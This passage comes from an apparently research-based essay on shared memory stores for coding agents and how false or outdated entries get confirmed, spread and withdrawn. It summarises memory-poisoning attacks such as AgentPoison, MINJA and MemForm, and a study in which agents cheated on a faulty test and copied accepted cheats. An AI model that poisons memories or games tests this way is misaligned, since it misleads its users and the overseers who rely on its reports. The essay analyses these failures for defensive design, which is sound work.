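The discount should be much smaller if each of the 300 agents really did exceed Stripe's limit and looked at the reply. The replies are then separate observations, and any model that can read a number could spot a wrong status code. The discount should be large again for a question that the test doesn't settle, such as whether a fix is secure, because the agents would have to rely on their shared model's judgement. Repeated answers from one model are weak evidence on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to graduate-level science questions that were each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question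 agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Flags need the same discount. A model trained before a software update may wrongly judge a correct new entry to be false, and every agent that relies on the model's memory instead of checking could flag the entry for that reason. Those flags would amount to little more than one mistaken opinion, but four of them would be enough to discredit any entry in cq.

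Limits based on identity don't address this. The 300 agents could belong to 300 organisations, so the count Wilson suggests would be at its highest. Allowing each identity only one confirmation per entry would not help either, because many identities can use the same model. Johnson's protocol relies on open participation to attract different models but doesn't require any particular mix. Recording each agent's model, as Mozilla.ai plans to do in cq, would at least make the repetition visible.

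### A record of origins has to be trustworthy too

A store could also record what each agent checked: the address and version of a page, the output of a command, or the ID of an earlier entry. Software could then group confirmations that trace back to the same source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends something similar for systems in which agents pass summaries to one another. It suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support. In its experiments, agents that read one shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material decided the outcome.

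Such a record would be incomplete even if every agent were honest. Two tutorials with different addresses may both have copied a mistake from the same forum post. An agent also can't list the training documents that shaped its judgement. Bara therefore warns that separate roots on record do not prove independence, since there may be a connection that nobody has recorded.

Agents' owners may not be honest either. Once independent confirmations count for more, an owner gains by hiding that a dozen agents read the same page, or by publishing that page at a dozen addresses. Logs from the software that runs an agent would be harder to falsify than the agent's own account, but an owner who controls that software could still alter them. Companies may also refuse to reveal which internal documents their agents read. Bara suggests that cryptography might let two parties prove that their reports share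 no recorded root without naming the roots. Bara leaves to future work how to design such a system and how to give owners incentives to report origins truthfully.

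## How a false entry is believed, rewritten and passed on

Knowing where confirmations came from matters most once agents start writing down what they have read. Suppose an agent misreads one of Stripe's replies and adds an entry with the wrong status code. A second agent searches for advice on payments, finds the entry and builds a program on it. Nobody has exceeded Stripe's limit yet, so the program passes its tests and the agent confirms the entry. It also adds a note on payment errors that repeats the wrong code in different words. A third agent now finds two entries that agree, although the second is based on the first.

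### Entering the store and turning up in a search

Researchers first studied these steps as deliberate attacks. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) summarises two early examples. In *AgentPoison* (2024), an attacker planted records tied to a hidden trigger in later requests. The attack worked at least 80% of the time, with planted records making up less than 0.1% of the memory. *MINJA* (2025) showed that an attacker without direct access to the memory could use ordinary requests to make the agent store harmful records. These attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time.

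The 0.1% is less surprising given that software retrieves entries by relevance. A false entry therefore competes only with others on the same subject, and a store of a million entries might contain just three of those.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of corrupting a memory while an agent forms it. In each of 1,016 pairs of cases built from invented scenarios, the agent formed one memory under clean conditions and another after the researchers had interfered with one part of the process. An attack succeeded if the second memory led the agent to the behaviour the attacker wanted. The researchers counted only questions that the agent had answered properly both without a memory and with the clean one. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions.

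| What the attacker changed | Individual records true? | Success rate, least to most affected of six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stored memory itself | No | 20% to 91% |
| Some of the experiences behind it | No | 19% to 79% |
| The context showing where a lesson applied | Yes | 47% to 71% |
| Which experiences the agent kept | Yes | 52% to 84% |
| The order in which it processed them | Yes | 37% to 95% |

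The average success rate across the five methods ranged from 35% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the agents answered in their own words, the range was 49% to 87%.

The fourth row matters most for a store with flags. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 96% of the questions when all the experiences were available, but on only 29% after the attacker had chosen which true experiences to keep. Someone could have a similar effect on a shared store, without writing anything false, by flagging inconvenient entries until agents stopped relying on them.

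Pan and colleagues tested five defences against these attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best reduced the average attack success rate only from 58.8% to 50.6%, mainly by making the order of experiences matter less. A keyword filter had no effect, probably because most of the harmful memories contained no suspicious words. The experiment tested agents that drew rules from their own experiences rather than searching a commons, and Pan and colleagues warn that it does not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice.

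### How a hedge becomes a fact

In many memory products, a language model reads the conversation, extracts what it takes to be facts and stores those instead of the original words. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what this does to a casual remark that Alice, a fictional employee, had received a promotion. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, turned all five wordings of the remark into a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A simpler store that saved each message word for word kept it as a remark. Changing the model that did the extracting made little difference, as each of the four models tested removed the hedge in at least four cases out of five.

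Kwon then gave the claim directly to agents that decided whether to grant Alice's requests. Her true clearance let her view files but not change them. The table shows how often each agent granted a request it should have refused.

| Wording of the record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is an administrator | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
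| The same, according to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, according to an official system (forged) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an administrator | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that fully accepted the claim would score 81% on this mix of requests, so the forged official source could not have raised the rate any further. The experiment therefore does not show that agents ignore authority altogether. The second row is more informative, because attributing the claim to an ordinary user should have made the agents more cautious. It had a large effect on only one of the five.

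Hedges worked much better, except for "reportedly", which four of the five models treated exactly like a plain assertion. In further tests with newer models, only GPT-5.4 discounted such hearsay almost completely.

The same thing can happen without any false statement. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their record and the agent wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the old claim as an unqualified fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each figure is based on only 16 requests.

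A warning label next to the record did not work reliably. In one test of the access agent, a note that nobody had verified the record cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to 71% for Llama, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the record was correct, a similar note made Claude Haiku 4.5 decline to decide 74% of the time. When Kwon told the agents that they must not trust the record, they stopped making wrong grants, but only because they stopped deciding anything that depended on the record, even when it was correct.

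Kwon gave three of the models a second source, a directory that listed Alice's real clearance, and they granted no requests wrongly and still approved the legitimate ones. The directory was correct by design, but a second entry that an agent had copied from the first would also have listed Alice as an administrator.

### A score beside a sentence

Like Kwon's label, a confidence score in cq appears next to an unqualified statement rather than inside it. Kwon's results suggest that some models would act on the statement whatever the score, while others would hesitate over good entries. cq's instruction file explains how to read the score, which may make models less likely to ignore it than Kwon's label, but Kwon did not test numerical scores.

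*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on counts. In the study, 168,480 agents running on 13 models chose among 48 new songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended any songs it liked. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

Compared with the recommendations of agents that saw no counts, the counts shifted agents' recommendations about nine times as much as download counts had shifted people's choices in a similar experiment published in 2006. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did. More capable models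 tended to follow the counts less.

The number of others who agree seems to matter less when a question has a right answer that an agent could check, which a song recommendation does not. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four older models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. When told that nine other language models had agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 16% of the time, only slightly more often than the 10% to 12% when they were told nothing about others' answers. When the prompt described the nine as experts in the subject, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time.

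Together, the two experiments suggest that a count of confirmations will influence an agent most when the agent can't easily check the entry. Earlier agents were also least likely to have checked such entries before confirming them.

Agents may check even less when a source has a good record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents playing repeated games verified a partner's information less after the partner had been reliable for several games, and cited that record as the reason. This is sensible while the partner stays reliable. In a shared store, agents with the same habit would run fewer real tests on entries that already have many confirmations, so each new confirmation would be weaker evidence than the last.

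Agents also respond to details that are weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note along with a correct, current value. Dating the note later than the correct value made the largest of these models 56 percentage points more likely to follow the note. An official-sounding source added only 14 points. Coding agents usually run on much larger models, but the result suggests that cq's date of latest confirmation could mislead them, because an agent that confirms an old entry without checking it makes the entry look recent. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), adding impossible statistics to a claim made models rely on it almost as much as adding valid ones did.

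A store could have software judge how trustworthy an entry sounds, but an attacker can simply write confidently. Singh built a system that estimated reliability from wording, and it gave one confidently phrased false claim a reliability of 0.96. Singh's remedy was to cap the estimate by how far the system trusted the source:

reliability = the smaller of (trust in the source, trust in the wording).

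If an unknown contributor has a trust of 0.2, their entry can't rise above 0.2, however it is worded. Flooding the system with false claims never worked under this rule but always worked against the simplest methods. But when a trusted agent restates a stranger's claim, the claim takes on that agent's trust unless the software tracks it through every rewrite. Singh describes such tracking but did not build it.

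Kwon's table suggests a simpler change, putting the doubt into the sentence itself. A store could return "One agent thought Stripe replied with 200, and nobody has checked" instead of a flat claim and a score of 0.5. Kwon tried something similar at the recording stage by instructing the extracting model to keep people's hedges. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agents still acted on statements that people had made with confidence. But the agents also declined to decide on 70% of the hearsay cases, up from 35%.

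### Notes that were true for someone else

A remark can lose its context as well as its hedge. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep one shared memory for several users. In its example, a user asks how many patients came last year. The agent takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers zero. A second user asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers two. It stores the exchange. When a third user asks the original question without explanation, the agent applies the second user's definition and wrongly answers two.

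Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions of this kind for two systems, one that queries hospital databases and one that helps in a Slack workspace. They gave the agents related tasks that the agents had solved without the conventions in memory. The stored conventions spoiled 57% to 71% of the runs, depending on the dataset. An ordinary office would probably see a lower rate, because the researchers picked conventions that could cause errors and tasks that those conventions might affect. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

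The kind of failure affects what feedback the store would receive. With one hospital database, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. A user who received one would have no reason to complain, and an agent reporting on the memory might even confirm it. With a more complicated database, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which someone would notice.

The researchers tried cleaning each exchange before saving it. A language model removed personal definitions and preferences, or saved nothing if it could not separate them from the useful part. This reduced contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% in the hospital databases, because the memory there also contained program code. For example, the cleaned text no longer mentioned a rounding rule, but the code still rounded the numbers, and later runs reused that code. This is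 a serious problem for stores that serve programmers, who may read an entry mainly for its code.

### Copying what the record rejects

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents would heed every flag if a store marked bad entries instead of removing them. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test's input, and told the agent to stop and report the problem if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

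When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An automatic check marked the submissions by running the visible tests, one of which was faulty, so it accepted the cheats.

Vaid then had another agent review the code. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record (34%) still cheated. Some might have cheated without seeing them. In a different experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after just reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A cleaner comparison changed only the cheat's status. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that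 the author had been penalized.

Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Cheat in the record without a label | 64% |
| The same, with a warning in the team chat | 21% |
| Cheat already marked as accepted, with the same kind of warning in the chat | 82% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note from an honest agent in the record | 93% |

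The chat warning named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. The note in the record appeared above the honest agent's own code and had almost no effect, since 96% had cheated without it. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, warnings had kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them.

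The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the result may not hold for every Claude model or every task.

Agents can still read a flagged entry and see how it works, as they could with the rejected cheats in Vaid. However, cheating let Vaid's agents pass a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, whereas an agent has little reason to use a status code flagged as wrong. Vaid's agents also knew from the start that cheating was forbidden, while a flag on an honest mistake may tell an agent something new. Flags should therefore work better on ordinary errors than Vaid's rejections did on cheats.

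The closest match is a fix that works but should not be used, such as making a program accept every security certificate. A flagged entry would show an agent stuck on a connection error exactly how to make the error go away. A store could reduce the temptation by replacing the code in such entries with a warning that names the danger. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread, but none of the 17 experiments tested this.

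cq's flags lack one feature of the warnings that worked. The successful chat messages explained what was wrong, while cq withholds the explanations that agents write with their flags. Timing may matter as well. A flag that arrives before any confirmations might do more good than one that arrives after five, even if the final counts are the same.

Vaid also found that the tendency to cheat mostly did not carry over through written notes. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A shared store is more like the notes than one long conversation, so specific bad methods are probably a greater danger there than a general willingness to break rules.

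### When entries cite one another

Agents that write back what they read can also produce circular citation. Suppose the agent with the wrong status code has recorded a guess. Another agent copies the claim into a project's documentation. A third finds the entry, looks for a second source, finds the documentation and confirms the entry. The first agent later sees the confirmation and deletes "probably" from its note. Every agent has been honest, and one has looked for outside evidence, but the claim is still based on one guess, a single evidence root in Bara's terms.

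The copy in the documentation is outside the store, so even a record of what each agent checked would not reveal that the confirmation is circular. In Shmueli's test of Context Hub, agents copied a false package name into an instruction file for later agents, which shows how easily such copies can be made.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Wenhui Chen, Jianlin Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent keeps reading its own output. The agent read several records from a store, answered a question and added its answer as a new record. No records were deleted, and the main runs began with 90% of them false. The stores usually ended with either few false records or almost only false ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, false records took over in all 20 runs.

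The share of false records can have a tipping point, which depends on how often agents copy the false records they read. Suppose 1% of records are false and an agent reads five, giving it nearly a 5% chance of seeing a false one. If it copies a false record 20% of the time, about 1% of its new records will be false and the share stays the same. If it copies more often, the share rises. In general, when false records are rare and an agent reads *k* records, the tipping point is a 1/*k* chance of copying. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold for stores that receive no outside correction, and it predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

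Agents repeated a falsehood more often when more of the records they read were false, and when they knew less about the subject. When every record was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Shared stores are meant for facts that models do not already know, so the 71% figure is probably more relevant.

A rule meant to keep out false records, which admitted a new record only if it agreed with the existing ones, made matters worse in this experiment. Most of the records were already false, so the rule kept out corrections, and the false share reached 99.3% with every model. Adding checked facts helped, and their timing mattered more than their number because the first few steps usually determined whether the store drifted towards true or false records. The exact rates depend on how the agent finds its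 records. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, and the share of runs that ended almost wholly false changed by 50 percentage points when the agent searched by similarity instead.

### When an error grows

Whether a false entry spreads depends on how many new copies it produces before someone removes it:

new copies per entry = retrievals per day × days before removal × chance that an agent acts on it × chance that the agent writes it back.

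Suppose agents retrieve a false entry 40 times a day and it stays in the store for five days. Half of the agents that retrieve it act on it, and 2% of those write the claim down again. The entry then produces 40 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 2 new copies. If each copy does the same, two copies lead to four and then to eight. Removing entries in half the time reduces the number of new copies to 1, so each entry only replaces itself. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to tell whether a disease will spread.

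The values are illustrative, since no study described here measured all four in one store. The table shows how the outcome changes with them.

| Case | New copies per entry | Total entries after five rounds of copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 2 | 63 |
| 60 retrievals a day instead of 40 | 3 | 364 |
| Removal after 2.5 days | 1 | 6 |
| Removal after 2.5 days, and half as many agents write the claim back | 0.5 | about 2 |

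The total includes the original and any copies that someone has since removed. Confirmations could produce the second case in a store that ranks entries by score, because an agent that confirms a false entry adds no copy but may bring the entry more readers.

A faster removal process helps only if somebody notices the error. An agent that copies a misspelled setting may flag the entry within an hour, but an agent that counts the wrong patients because of a false entry sees nothing unusual. False entries will therefore tend to last longest when their harm is hard to see, and an average removal time for the whole store would hide this. Removing the original entry also leaves any existing copies in place.

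Agents that check more carefully are less likely to act on the false entry, but they may have little reason to check. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that errors can spread through a shared memory faster than each agent's own checks can contain them, because every agent trusts the memory. Copies can also be stopped when they are written. If software recognised half of the rewritten copies as duplicates and refused them, the starting value of 2 would fall to 1. If the store instead treated each duplicate as support for the original, as Spark does, it would have fewer copies but a more convincing false entry.

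The model probably overstates growth within a single store, because copies of one claim compete for the same readers. If 40 searches a day concern the subject and each returns only one copy, the copies would together produce 40 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.4 new ones a day. If each copy lasts five days, their number would level off at about two. By contrast, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which agents chatted in random pairs, so each conversation could reach a new agent, and an image designed to override a model's safety rules spread among up to a million agents.

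A claim in a shared store spreads in that way only if its copies reach agents that would not have found the original. This can happen when an agent rewrites the entry with different tags, copies it into another project or words it more generally. In Wilson's example, an agent turned one company's 15-second timeout into advice for all internal services, so the new version would appear in searches by companies that had never used the original service.

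## Outdated and withdrawn entries

The longer a false entry stays in the store, the further it can spread, and an entry that used to be true can stay for a very long time. If Stripe changed its status code to 429, the old entry would keep its high score even if every agent that confirmed it had exceeded the limit and read the reply itself. Checking where the confirmations came from wouldn't reveal the problem, because they were good evidence of how the service behaved before the change.

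### What happened to old answers on Stack Overflow

On the older Stack Overflow site, people point out outdated answers in comments. For *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments that called an answer "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They left out threads where the question or an answer used the same word, since those might be about an old technology. This gave them 52,177 answers with their comments. In a random sample, a quarter were false alarms, so they kept sampling until they had 669 obsolete answers.

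In 58.4% of the 52,177 cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so most of these answers were probably already obsolete when posted. In one case, another user pointed out after three minutes that the recommended class was obsolete. But readers look most closely at new answers, so the figure may reflect when they check as much as when answers go out of date, and an answer that became wrong in its fifth year might never receive a comment.

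Readers appear to have missed many such answers. The 52,177 are only about 0.2% of the 23 million answers on the site at the time. Yet of 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols, half cited one that a newer RFC had replaced. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not directly comparable because citing a replaced RFC doesn't make an answer wrong.

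A comment seldom led to a correction. Users updated 20.5% of the 669 answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after 118 days on average. They updated only 5.7% of the answers that cited replaced RFCs. Zhang and colleagues found no case where the asker moved the "accepted" mark to a different answer after such a comment.

Nearly four fifths of the comments pointing out obsolete answers gave some evidence, and 44.8% of the obsolete answers had a comment with a working solution. The answer's author wrote the comment in only 24.3% of cases, and someone who had never taken part in the thread wrote it in 38.2%. A human reader could scroll down and find the correction, but an agent that receives only an entry's text and score would not see it.

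### Withdrawn rules that still came back

A software-run store could remove an outdated entry from its search results as soon as somebody withdrew it. Many memory systems instead keep the old record but mark it invalid, so that people can later check what an agent knew on a given date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops agents from using the record.

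They tested five systems: Graphiti and Zep, which share an engine, and mem0, langmem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, an old record permitted something harmful and its replacement forbade it. One old rule, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. The researchers stored both records and asked an ordinary question about the subject. An agent then read the retrieved text and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models each ran every scenario ten times, for a total of 810 runs per system.

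They loaded the records in two ways. In the first, they wrote each record in the system's own format and marked the withdrawal where the system supported that. In the second, they supplied plain text describing the change and left the software to detect that the old record no longer applied.

| System | Change described in plain text | Records written in directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphiti | Marked the old record in 4 of 9 scenarios | Returned it, and agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of runs |
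| Zep | Marked it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications | Zep does not allow this |
| mem0, normal settings | Marked it in none | Withheld it |
| mem0, filter switched off | Marked it in none | Returned it, and agents took the unsafe action in 42.1% of runs |
| langmem | Marked it in none | Deleted it |
| cognee | Marked it in none | Deleted it |

When Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the old record, they ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. The marks were correct, but the search did not use them. A filter that removed marked records reduced unsafe actions from 699 in 1,620 runs to none. The two mem0 rows differ in only one setting.

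Shen and colleagues' conclusion that no system enforces withdrawal by default is a little too strong, because mem0, langmem and cognee hid the old record from the agent when the researchers wrote the records in directly. These three systems failed when given plain text, which is probably how most changes would reach a store. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, a 2026 test of memory systems, asking an agent to forget something usually changed nothing in the store. The simplest kind of store saved the request as another record, while langmem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete.

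*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found the same fault in Graphiti with real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete played for. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, a much better rate than with the policies. But its normal search put the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% when the search used the marks.

The agents in Shen and colleagues' test could not have reliably spotted the withdrawn record, because they received only each record's text, not its mark or date. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear relation to capability. The researchers suspect the old records ranked first because their wording was more absolute, for example "must be blocked" rather than "are monitored". They wrote the records themselves, so other pairs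 might rank differently.

### The old rule in an agent's own notes

The filter no longer worked fully once an agent had acted on the old rule and recorded its decision. When the researchers wrote that decision into Graphiti as a new record, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter, and the third agent did so in 83.1%. The new record had no mark because nobody had withdrawn it. When the decision went through Graphiti's usual processing instead, the software stored only 43 of 358 notes and marked 21 of those as superseded, so the rates were only 7.5% to 12.8%. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions would be closer to the first case.

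Having a second agent consult the same store did little to catch unsafe choices. The reviewing agent searched with its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of runs, or 81.7% if the first agent had left no note. In Bara's terms, both agents were reporting from one root. Filtering the results for every agent brought all of these rates to zero, but an application that filtered only the first agent's results would not protect the reviewer.

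### Summaries, indexes and other copies

Software can also make its own copies, as when a memory product turns a message into a fact, includes the fact in a daily summary and stores both in a search index. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted secrets in long conversations, let a model write memories about them and then deleted the original messages. Someone with all the files could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. When the researchers made the originals permanently unreadable but kept the memories derived from them, 67 were still recoverable.

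Some of the places searched matter only if someone steals the files. For example, mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table, which an agent's ordinary search would not read. Derived summaries matter more for outdated entries, because a search can return those summaries as current.

Ameur and colleagues propose encrypting each memory with a key computed from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying the key to one message then makes every memory derived from it unreadable, wherever the copies are. This also destroys memories that merely had the message in view. If someone withdraws a random fraction *p* of the messages and each memory draws on *f* of them, the share of memories that survives is about

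(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If 1% of messages are withdrawn and each summary draws on 100 messages, about 37% of summaries (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) have no withdrawn source, and the other 63% are lost. If each summary draws on four messages, about 4% are lost. The measured losses were 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions and 3.8% for memories written from four messages at a time. A store of short entries with few sources is therefore much easier to correct than one of long summaries.

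*MemTX* (2026) describes a less drastic method. Withdrawing a record also revokes the beliefs derived from it and quarantines summaries, index entries and shared copies until the software can rebuild them from the remaining sources. This works only for items whose sources the software recorded.

Recalculating outdated values can introduce new errors. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied values that a model derives from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts" under that person's own definition. After the definition changed, a memory system that missed the change gave correct values for 7.5% of the affected items. A system that detected nearly every change and had a small model recalculate the values was correct for 6.7%. Having the model write a program to compute the values closed most of the gap in accuracy with an exact calculation.

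cq's design leaves one kind of copy in place deliberately. When an organisation's entry enters the public commons, Wilson keeps the organisation's own copy active. If agents later flag the public version as stale, the organisation receives a notice and decides for itself. That is sensible, because an internal system may still behave in the old way. But if nobody reads the notice, agents there will continue to use the old entry.

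### Letting scores decay

The simplest remedy needs no one to notice the change. The score falls as time passes since the last confirmation. With a half-life of 90 days,

score = score at last confirmation × 0.5^(days since then / 90).

The Beta rule scores an entry with ten confirmations at 11/12, or about 0.92. Under this formula, each new confirmation restores the score to 0.92. A gentler version halves the weight of each confirmation every 90 days and then applies the Beta rule to the remaining weight. After 90 days, the ten confirmations count as five, and the score is 6/7, or about 0.86.

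| Entry | Score itself halves | Weight of each confirmation halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, confirmed today | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correct, no confirmation for 90 days | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Correct, no confirmation for 180 days | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Correct, no confirmation for 360 days | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, but an agent confirms it every ten days | 0.85 or higher | 0.93 or higher |

The first version gives a correct entry a score of 0.06 after a year without reports, as if it were almost certainly false, even though the reports stopped only because nobody needed the entry. This would happen every year to an entry about a tax service that companies use annually. Meanwhile, the wrong entry stays near the top because agents confirm it out of habit. cq's planned 90-day rule has the same weakness.

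The second version treats correct entries better because their scores drift towards 0.5 ("unknown") instead of zero as the evidence ages. But it is slower to demote an entry that has become false. If the fact changes just after the last confirmation and no more reports arrive, the score stays above 0.7 for about 262 days, compared with 35 days in the first version. A shorter half-life would help with fast-moving software but hurt entries about things that rarely change. Restarting the clock only when an agent reports a fresh test would help with both.

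Decay also leaves the entry in the store, and *Always-On Agents* notes that the right query can still retrieve it. In Murshed's tests, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated fact first for 53.0% of questions. Favouring recent records reduced this to 20.3%, but for over 90% of questions the first five results still contained both the old and the current version.

### Limiting an entry to a software version

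An entry can instead state which versions it applies to. An agent's software can read a project's version numbers from its files, and the store can leave out entries that do not match. Unlike decay, this method responds to the version change itself and does not lower the score of a correct entry about an old version.

Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete Stack Overflow answers still worked for users of older systems, so they advised against simply deleting them. Deprecated third-party libraries made 31.7% of the answers obsolete, and changes in programming languages 30.9%, so the answers could often have been labeled with the version they applied to. They recommended that people who post answers add such labels, and Stack Overflow's staff were interested in generating them.

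An agent that finds a bug in version 4.2 doesn't know that version 5 will fix it, so it can't tell where the entry's version range should end. If it writes "4.2 only", the store hides the entry from users of 4.3 who have the same bug. If it writes "4.2 and later", the entry becomes false once version 5 fixes the bug. The store could treat 4.2 as tested and later versions as unknown until an agent reports from one of them. Confirmations would then need to include a version number, which cq's confirmation requests don't.

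Some facts have no version number. A company can change its approval policy, or an online service its limits, without publishing one. An expiry date can cover some of these cases if the author knows when the rule ends. Under its normal settings, mem0 withheld the records whose expiry dates Shen and colleagues had set to a past date.

### Replacing the old entry

The third remedy is to link the old entry to a newer one and return only the newer. The old entry has to be hidden because models can repeat it even when they also see the correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, including the current fact, and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When one unrelated statement was swapped for an outdated version of that fact, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for one small model and to 87.8% for a larger one.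 All 50 new errors repeated the outdated value.

The "current" facts in that test were invented, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated ones often matched what the models had learned in training. This may have exaggerated the effect, but outdated information about software can also match what a model learned, because its training data often predates the latest release.

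Murshed compared two methods, only one of which removed outdated versions of statements from the store. Both returned the correct statement first for all 468 test questions, but a model reading the first five results answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the method that removed outdated versions and 32.7% with the other. When the results showed the year of each statement, the model scored 98.3% with both. Adding dates is an easy fix if the dates are right, but the models in Hu and Ramachandran's study relied more on an outdated note when it carried a later date. A store should therefore show when somebody observed a fact, not just when an agent last confirmed the entry.

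Before the software can replace an old entry, it has to recognise that a new entry contradicts the old one. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that text similarity is a poor test for this, because sentences that contradicted a stored fact were about as similar to it on average (0.81) as sentences that restated it (0.80). Changing "1800 seconds" to "3600 seconds" alters the text less than rewording the sentence does. In a store such as Spark, which counts restatements as support for an older entry, a correction could raise the score of the entry it corrects if the store recognised restatements by similarity alone.

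MemStrata, Yadav's memory system, uses a fixed rule instead. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the program's session timeout", "is" and "1800 seconds". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata retires the old one. When a model had to answer, it gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions with ordinary retrieval, depending on the type of change, and for 0% to 3% with MemStrata. With ordinary retrieval, the error rate was lowest for package versions, where the model could guess that the higher number was newer.

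The test sentences came from templates, with 20 to 30 cases of each type. On less regular prose, the software extracted only about 44% of the facts correctly. In Murshed's tests, a method that matched exact names put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Software that linked short forms to full names in the store and in the question reached 83.1%. Agents from many companies would probably describe the same fault in even more varied ways.

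A later observation can also invalidate an earlier memory without mentioning it, and *STALE* (2026) collects 400 such scenarios. In *TRACE* (2026), a program first proposes pairs that might conflict, and a second check compares the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later conversation about trains does not.

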